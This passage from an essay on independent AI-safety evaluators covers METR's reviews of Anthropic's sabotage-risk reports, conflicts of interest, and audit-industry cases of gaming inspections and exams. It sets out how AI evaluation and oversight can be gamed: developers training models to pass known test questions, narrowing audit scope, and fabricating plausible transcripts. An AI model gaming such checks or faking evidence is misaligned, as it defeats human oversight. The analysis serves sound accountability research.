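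In an earlier case that went better, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions Anthropic had made to its risk report. METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the reasons it gave publicly were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise one important redacted passage, about how much more computing power had gone into a newer model, and Anthropic added some of that information to the public version.

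Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But both reasons can apply to the same detail. A training method that would speed up a rival is a trade secret, and publishing it might also intensify a dangerous race. An evaluator that has seen the redacted text can assess the developer's reason for removing it, as METR did in 2025, and that assessment is worth more than the developer's own explanation.

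The Forum's conditions might not have changed the result in November, because they allow redactions to protect critical intellectual property. Someone would have to decide whether the information in each redaction was critical, and the developer should not decide alone. A cleared reviewer could make those decisions and check after a year whether each redaction was still needed.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

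Critics have also questioned METR's personal ties to AI developers. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

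In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that under accountants' rules METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company.

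Accountants do take such ties seriously. In 2016 EY agreed to pay $9.3 million after the SEC found that two of its partners had become too close to clients, one of them through a romance with a client's chief accounting officer. But the rules don't ban every tie. An American auditor may hire someone from a client, for example, as long as that person doesn't help audit any period in which they worked there. METR could adopt the same rule for its recruit from Anthropic, and could keep staff with close friends or relatives at a developer away from work on that developer. Excluding everyone with such ties would be impractical in a small field, and would remove many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, since a developer can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

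Other critics object to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Evaluators who already believe that AI is likely to cause disaster might be too harsh, whereas friendship with a developer's staff might make them too lenient. METR's record doesn't clearly support either accusation. In May, it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. A few verdicts can't rule out bias, though, and a reader who knows only that an evaluator has these ties can't tell whether its verdicts are likely to be too harsh or too lenient.

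### What could be measured

Measuring conduct would avoid arguments about motives. Several measures are possible, but hardly any data exist yet.

| Measure | What it would need | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adverse findings, by who paid | Disclosed payments, and similar models in each group | Too few, with payment often undisclosed |
| Results bunched just inside a threshold | Many results measured against the same number | One well-known figure |
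| Changes between draft and final report | Both versions, with a reason for each change | A few METR reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| Redactions, by reason | A log with the developer's reason and the evaluator's opinion | Partial accounts by METR |
| Contracts lost after bad news | A public list of every engagement, including those that ended early | Too few to compare |

A comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators would need about 80 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group reported adverse findings in 20% of cases and the other in 40%. But Anthropic and OpenAI have together named seven arrangements with outside evaluators. Even a large sample could mislead if careful developers tended to hire paid evaluators and careless ones relied on volunteers. Assigning evaluators to models at random would solve this, but developers would have to give up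 choosing their evaluators.

Detecting bunching requires fewer results. Suppose that honest results would land in a narrow band just inside a danger threshold 10% of the time, and that manipulating the numbers would raise this to 30%. About 25 independent results would usually be enough to distinguish the two. But the test is hard to apply because frontier evaluations rarely share a numerical threshold. The best-known figure near one is the 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's indicator, when the threshold was 2. A single such figure is no evidence of manipulation, because any quantity that rises past 2 has to pass 1.97 first.

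Drafts are easier to collect. METR (2026) published two versions of its March review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it did with its May review. The number of issues in each version is hard to interpret on its own. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and that some issues in the final version were new. Without that explanation, the drop could look like an evaluator giving in to pressure. A useful record would follow each issue separately and show whether the developer fixed it, the evaluator changed its mind because of new evidence, or the issue disappeared without explanation.

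The most direct way to estimate how often an evaluator reports what it finds would be to compare its full report with the public one. If the full version contained 12 serious findings and the public version 9, the reporting rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 95%. Someone who received both versions, such as OpenAI's committee in Transluce's case, could publish the two counts without revealing any secret, though an independent reviewer would be more credible. Neither could count findings that the evaluator left out of both versions unless they also saw its notes and early drafts.

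Evaluators might censor themselves if reporting bad news loses them contracts. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, found that American audit offices that reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls afterwards grew more slowly in clients and fees. If AI developers renewed 90% of contracts after favourable reports and 60% after unfavourable ones, researchers would need about 30 contracts of each kind to detect the difference reliably. METR's experience at Anthropic is reassuring so far, since it criticised the company's evidence in May and had staff working inside the company by August.

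A dispute at OpenAI may soon provide another case. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that in early December Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. A log of redactions would miss this kind of restriction, because evaluators can't include evidence they never see in a draft report. Apollo complained with most of its four months remaining, which is a good sign about its conduct. Whether OpenAI widens the scope and invites Apollo back will be evidence of how complaining publicly affects an evaluator.

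## Which measures would be gamed, and how

Once governments or customers choose AI evaluators by some measure, every evaluator will have a reason to raise its score, and there will usually be easier ways to do that than finding more problems.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He argued that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes a simpler version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The original regularity may have been real, but Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that it can depend heavily on the institutions that existed when people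 collected the data.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail, only one of which requires someone to work against the regulator.

A regulator that picks the evaluators with the highest scores is selecting partly for luck. Suppose evaluators' true detection rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a test on 24 planted faults adds a random error of about the same size. An evaluator that scores 80% then has an expected true rate of only 70%. A longer test would shrink this gap, but any imperfect measure would leave some of it.

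A measure can also stop tracking quality at extreme values. Financial auditors who did more of their work before the client's year end made fewer mistakes, but an auditor who did all of it by then could not check the final figures. A regulator may also change a measure without changing what linked it to quality. If well-organised firms both start early and audit carefully, ordering a disorganised firm to start early will not make it more careful.

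In the remaining case, people learn what the regulator counts and use it to serve their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a customer paid AI evaluators for every harmful answer they extracted, the evaluators might submit one harmful answer in a hundred different wordings.

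### When counted work crowds out the rest

An evaluator can game a measure without faking anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus then affects how the worker divides attention between tasks as well as how hard they try. Their example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

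An AI evaluator with 100 hours faces a similar choice. Customers can count the standard tests it runs, at one an hour, but not the time it spends reading transcripts and following up odd behaviour. In this invented example:

problems found = 0.3 × √(counted hours) + 0.4 × √(uncounted hours)

Because of the square roots, an evaluator finds less in each extra hour on a task than in the hour before. The best split is 36 counted hours and 64 uncounted ones, where the evaluator would find the same 0.025 of a problem with one more hour of either.

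| Counted hours (tests run) | Uncounted hours | Problems from counted work | Problems from uncounted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 36 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 84 | 16 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If a bonus for each test led the evaluator to work as in the last row of the table, the number of tests would nearly triple and the number of problems found would fall by 40%. The evaluator might work longer hours to earn more, but it would need about 278 hours of standard tests to find five problems again.

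In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest version, even a tiny bonus moves the worker to the table's last row, because an hour of either task is equally tiring and only one of them pays. Evaluators with some professional pride would probably shift less, and in the table a small shift does little harm. It may therefore be tolerable to give a partial measure some weight, but awarding every contract on it would not be.

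Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk. They assume that the worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and will divide it as the employer asks, which seems reasonable for evaluators who care about AI safety. This is an argument for paying AI evaluators a fixed fee, as the Gujarat reform paid auditors in its first year. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat's second year also fits the model, because the engineering colleges could re-measure the same pollutants as the auditors.

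Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A government could pay one firm for each standard test it runs, and pay a second firm a flat fee to investigate anything that looked strange. The second firm's investigations would suffer if people learn where to look by running the tests themselves.

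John Keyser, an accounting professor whom Bramwell quotes, similarly warned that the PCAOB's rule on audit metrics might lead firms to move effort away from activities that improve audits. The PCAOB withdrew the rule before it took effect, so nobody can check his prediction.

### The stolen inspection lists

The best-documented case of gaming in auditing involves the PCAOB's inspections. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. SEC staff were highly critical, and KPMG made better inspection results a priority. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how some of the firm's senior people then gamed the inspections, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

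In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official from the team that inspected its audits. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. KPMG had already locked almost all of those files, and nobody seems to have altered them. But his superiors told him to explain to some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which would help them prepare answers for the inspectors. He also gave information about the criteria to a consultant KPMG was paying to predict the following year's choices.

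In March 2016 a PCAOB inspection leader who had just missed a promotion telephoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out 13 names from the new list of companies whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on those companies but was still within the 45 days auditors had to assemble a final file. KPMG staff reviewed the files for seven banks on the list and proposed changes. To hide the reason, a partner told the audit teams that the review covered all 35 banks in an existing quality programme.

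PCAOB inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on banks' general allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they made no comments on it. They marked two of the reviewed audits as "positive quality events", meaning audits so good that the PCAOB wanted to know why. After it learned of the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits and found deficient work on loan allowances in six.

Reworking the files may not explain the whole difference, because the PCAOB may have picked riskier banks the second time and KPMG's quality programme may have done some good. But reworking a file after the auditor has signed the opinion cannot improve the audit that investors relied on. Inspections were informative because the files showed what the auditor had done, and once KPMG knew which files the PCAOB would open, it could shape them to suit the inspector. If the PCAOB had published the 2016 results,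 outsiders would have seen a sharp improvement, much as they did in 2025, and could not have told how much of it was real.

In 2017 KPMG obtained the list again, this time while the audits were still under way. One executive called the information "too good not to use", and KPMG gave extra help to two audits on a preliminary version of the list. Those audits may really have improved, but inspectors would have been wrong to treat them as typical of the firm's work. Then a partner who was warned about her own audit suspected a leak. Others passed her concerns to KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone changed the files.

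KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A former KPMG partner was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and a former PCAOB official to nine months, according to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Those convictions no longer stand. In 2022, an appeals court ruled in a separate case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. By March 2024, courts had thrown out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had dropped the charges against the two convicted at trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). The appeals ruling was about what the fraud law covers, so it does not cast doubt on KPMG's account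 of how the lists leaked.

### Cheating on exams

American accountants typically need 120 hours of continuing education every three years. KPMG's training requirements looked sound because its auditors had to pass an online exam after each internal course as well as attend it. Those who failed three times had to stop audit work until they passed.

KPMG auditors at every level, including partners in charge of audits, sent one another the answers to training exams. Others found that they could lower an exam's pass mark, usually 70%, by changing a number in its link. Some of them passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right, and 28 people changed the mark at least four times. Some of the misconduct involved exams for training that the SEC had ordered after KPMG mishandled the audit of an oil and gas company. The courses also earned formal credits, so cheaters' hours would probably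 have counted in full under the training metric that the PCAOB later proposed.

The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) reports that a significant number of EY staff cheated on the ethics exam for their accounting licences. EY also led the SEC to believe it had no current problem, although someone had already told the firm about possible cheating. The PCAOB (2024) found that hundreds of people at KPMG's Dutch firm, including its head of assurance, had shared answers between 2017 and 2022. The PCAOB fined the head of assurance $150,000 and permanently barred him. The firm claimed to have known nothing before a whistleblower came forward in July 2022, but members of the two boards that reviewed this claim had taken part in the cheating. The PCAOB (2025) then found similar cheating at three other Dutch firms, and Soyoung Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator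 Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* reports an earlier case.

| Firm | Year | Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, United States | 2019 | SEC | $50 million, including for the inspection lists |
| KPMG, Australia | 2021 | PCAOB | $450,000 |
| EY, United States | 2022 | SEC | $100 million, including for misleading the SEC |
| KPMG, Netherlands | 2024 | PCAOB | $25 million, including for false statements |
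| Deloitte and PwC, Netherlands | 2025 | PCAOB | $3 million each |
| EY, Netherlands | 2025 | PCAOB | $2.5 million |

The two American firms admitted the facts, while the Dutch firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fines have not ended the cheating. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that a partner uploaded course materials to an AI tool to answer questions in a test about AI and was fined A$10,000. KPMG Australia had caught more than two dozen staff using AI in internal exams that financial year. The world's largest accounting body gave up remote exams in late 2025 because its safeguards could not keep pace with cheating. AI evaluators use these tools in their work, so they would be at least as hard to examine remotely.

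These cases don't show that most auditors cheat. Junior staff committed most of the misconduct at KPMG in the United States, and many people did it only once. But an honest firm and a dishonest one could both have an exam pass rate close to 100%. A partner's suspicion exposed the leaked lists, and a whistleblower prompted the Dutch firm to investigate. Anyone who measures evaluators should therefore also give the evaluators' staff a safe way to report cheating.

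### Ten measures for AI evaluators

The table below applies these lessons to AI. "Documented" means people have gamed a similar measure in another industry. The other entries are conjecture, since hardly anyone has yet rewarded AI evaluators based on these measures.

| Measure | Who gains from a better figure | Cheapest way to improve it | Sign that this has happened | Counter | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
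| Hours | Evaluator | Log more time for the same work | Hours rise but the records do not grow | Compare timesheets with system logs | Conjecture |
| Credentials | Evaluator and certifier | Share exam answers or pick the easiest certificate | Nearly everyone passes, often with identical answers | Supervised exams with fresh questions | Documented in accounting |
| Access level | Evaluator and developer | Grant access that nobody has time to use | Logs show few systems opened | Report the access used | Conjecture |
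| Number of tests | Evaluator | Run near-copies of one test | Results rise and fall together | Count distinct behaviours tested | Conjecture |
| Number of findings | Evaluator | Split one flaw into many or report trivia | Many findings share a cause | Outsiders merge and grade the findings | Conjecture |
| Report-template score | Evaluator and developer | Fill every item with standard wording | Different reports share the same text | Check random items against the file | Conjecture |
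| Inspection pass rate | Evaluator | Learn which files the inspector will open and rework them | Late edits to those files | Lock files before choosing any | Documented in accounting |
| Agreement with other evaluators | Both evaluators | Copy or guess the other's verdict | Agreement drops when verdicts are secret | Collect sealed verdicts | Conjecture |
| Planted-fault score | Evaluator | Recognise the test and take extra care | Scores drop in blind tests | Blind tests that include clean models | Partly documented in laboratories |
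| Incident record | Evaluator and developer | Agree on a narrow scope | Incidents keep falling outside the scope | List those incidents separately | Conjecture |

Measures of access are unusual because neither the developer nor the evaluator has a reason to correct an inflated figure. Suppose a developer opens 50 internal systems to an evaluator for six weeks, and the evaluator has time to look at only five. Both can advertise the figure of 50, the developer to show its openness and the evaluator to show its privileged position. A reader would learn more from a list of the five systems and the evaluator's reasons for choosing them.

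An evaluator can inflate or reduce the number of findings it reports. One that wants to impress the public might report the same weakness ten times in different words, while one that wants to please the developer might combine ten weaknesses into a single mild paragraph. Someone outside both organisations would have to group the findings by cause and severity before the count was useful. Even then, the count should be reported with a false alarm rate.

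Credentials could also deteriorate without any cheating. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, expect more organisations to offer certificates for AI auditors and to compete on price and speed, which could lower the standard of training. They infer this from incentives and report no case of it happening. They want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. These would limit how far certifiers could lower their standards but might not prevent cheating, since KPMG's auditors cheated on training that already had a minimum number of hours and a pass mark.

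Laboratory evidence on the gaming of planted faults is only partial, because the blood lead study could not establish how much of the gap between announced and disguised samples came from special care. An AI evaluator might also learn, over several rounds, how a particular tester plants faults and build a tool to recognise the traces. Its score could then rise from 60% to 90% even though it found no more natural faults. The improvement would largely disappear when a different team planted the next set, so the organiser should change testers from time to time.

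### What developers can do

Even when every evaluator is honest, a developer can get a better result by hiring several and publishing only the most favourable report. The strong evaluator in the earlier example reports 63% of serious problems, so it passes a faulty model 37% of the time. If a developer quietly hires three equally good evaluators who work independently, it can publish a clean report on a faulty model 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). If 200 of 1,000 models are faulty, a model with a published clean report would then have a 16% chance of a serious problem, instead of 9% with a single evaluator.

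A developer that knows one evaluator is lenient needs to hire only that one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A public register would also help if developers had to enter every evaluation before it started and could not remove entries later. If a developer commissioned three evaluations and published only the most favourable, the register would show that two reports were unpublished, but not that the third evaluator was lenient. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, someone else would have to assign them.

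A developer can game an audit by narrowing its scope, even if the evaluator is excellent. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk that audits should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction. A developer with weak security could commission a thorough test of misuse only and truthfully announce a good result. Apollo Research's dispute with OpenAI shows that a developer and its evaluator may disagree about how narrow the scope is. If every report marked each of the four risks as "examined", "partly examined" or "not examined", readers would notice a convenient omission.

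The developer can also change what the evaluator is studying. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020, and cites companies that supplied late, incomplete or incorrect data. Such changes can affect a study in the same way as deception even when they aren't meant to deceive. The paper also warns that providers can game fairness measures when they can anticipate the audit procedure. An AI developer that knew the test questions could train a model to answer them safely without making it safer elsewhere, so evaluators have good reason to keep some questions private.

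Finally, a developer can quote an accurate result without its limits. If an evaluator searches 3,000 random records and finds no sabotage, the developer can truthfully say "Independent experts found no sabotage," but this is misleading without the evaluator's upper limit on how much sabotage the search could have missed. A developer can also cite an evaluator's good score on one kind of test to support its findings on another. Finding 80% of planted faults in tests of flattery and invented citations is weak evidence that an evaluator can detect biological dangers. Contracts could require the developer to use a short summary, written by the evaluator, that states the result's scope and limits, and could let the evaluator publicly correct misleading quotations.

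### What makes a measure hard to game

A dishonest evaluator has to weigh what it saves by faking work against what it risks:

expected gain from faking = cost saved − (chance of a check × chance that the checker reports it × penalty)

Suppose faking an evaluation saves $20,000, an inspector checks one evaluation in five, and every check exposes the fraud. The penalty then has to exceed $100,000 for faking to lose money on average. Each part of this calculation suggests a condition that a good measure should meet.

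An evaluator should not be able to predict when it will be measured. An evaluator that knows which fifth of its work the inspector will check can fake the other four-fifths without risk, however large the penalty. The PCAOB's system failed in this way when its inspection lists leaked. KPMG also had a consultant trying to predict the PCAOB's choices. Random selection would make that impossible.

Faking a measure should take as much effort as doing the work. People could avoid studying for the exam because changing the pass mark in a web link took seconds. An AI system can now write thousands of plausible transcripts quickly, so transcripts are hard to fake only if an inspector can compare them with records on the developer's servers and the developer is not helping the evaluator cheat.

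Someone with no stake in the result should compute the measure. The firms ran their own training exams, so they were grading themselves. The PCAOB as an organisation had no reason to flatter KPMG, but the people who leaked its secrets had personal motives. One had just joined KPMG, another hoped for a job there, and a third was angry about a missed promotion. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The same rule should apply to inspectors who want to join an evaluator.

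The next table applies the three conditions to each measure, assuming a sensible design rather than current practice.

| Measure | Unpredictable? | As costly to fake as to do? | Computed by someone with no stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | No | No | No, the evaluator keeps the timesheets |
| Credentials | Only the questions | Yes, if the exam is well supervised | Yes, if the certifier does not compete for candidates |
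| Access level | No | No | No, both sides like a high figure |
| Number of tests | No | No | Possible, from server logs |
| Number of findings | No | No, trivia is cheap | Possible, if outsiders grade the findings |
| Report-template score | No, the template is public | No | Yes, any reader can do it |
| Inspection pass rate | Yes, with random selection | Mostly, if server records back up the file | Yes, with an independent inspector |
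| Agreement with other evaluators | Partly, if a lottery selects the work to repeat | No, guessing is cheap | Yes, if a third party collects sealed verdicts |
| Planted-fault score | Yes, in a blind test | Mostly, since finding the fault is the work | Yes, if an outside body keeps the answers |
| Incident record | Yes | No, a narrow scope is cheap | Partly, since developers decide what to disclose |

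Surprise inspections and blind tests on planted faults come closest to meeting all three conditions, but nobody has yet set up either for evaluators of frontier AI. Combining a weak measure with a better one can make the weak one somewhat harder to game. For example, an inspector could compare the timesheets with system logs for a few randomly chosen days, which would make inventing hours riskier.

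A measure that is hard to game can still be useless. If an inspector scored evaluators by rolling dice, nobody could game the score, but it would have nothing to do with the evaluators' work.

### Whether secret tests are fair

Evaluators can reasonably object to secret tests that keep changing. They cannot tell whether a poor result reflects poor work or an unusually hard set of questions. Customers cannot easily compare this year's 70% with last year's 60%. Secrecy can also hide bias, such as an inspector choosing the messiest files of an evaluator it dislikes.

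Most of the rules can be public, though, including what counts as a serious fault and how the inspector grades each file. The list of files to be inspected needs to be secret only until evaluators can no longer change them. The PCAOB's 2016 list was useful to KPMG because it existed while the firm could still change its files. KPMG has since cut the time for assembling a file from 45 days to two business days, which leaves less opportunity for this kind of abuse. An inspector of AI evaluations could remove the opportunity entirely by requiring evaluators to lock their files when they publish, then choosing which to inspect by public lottery the next day. Nobody could leak the list in time for evaluators to change their files, and everyone could see that the inspector had not singled anyone out.

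A lottery cannot protect planted faults, which have to stay secret until the evaluator has finished. But once the outside body reveals its sealed description of the fault, the evaluator could challenge any fault that was impossible to find or never present.

Repeating some of the faults each year would make the scores easier to compare. Suppose evaluators found 60% of all planted faults last year and 70% this year, but found 55% of the 20 faults used in both tests each time. The overall score probably rose because the new faults were easier, not because the evaluators improved. With only 20 shared faults, this check is rough, since an evaluator that finds 11 of them has a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 77%. Shared faults may also leak, so the tester should replace a few each year and check whether scores on the older ones rise suspiciously fast.

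Evaluators should also be able to respond to a finding before it becomes public, as Brundage and colleagues would let developers correct factual errors in an audit. A small evaluator with only two or three files could still suffer from one unlucky draw. The inspector could therefore publish the finding but withdraw accreditation only after several poor results, or sooner if it discovered that the evaluator had invented evidence.
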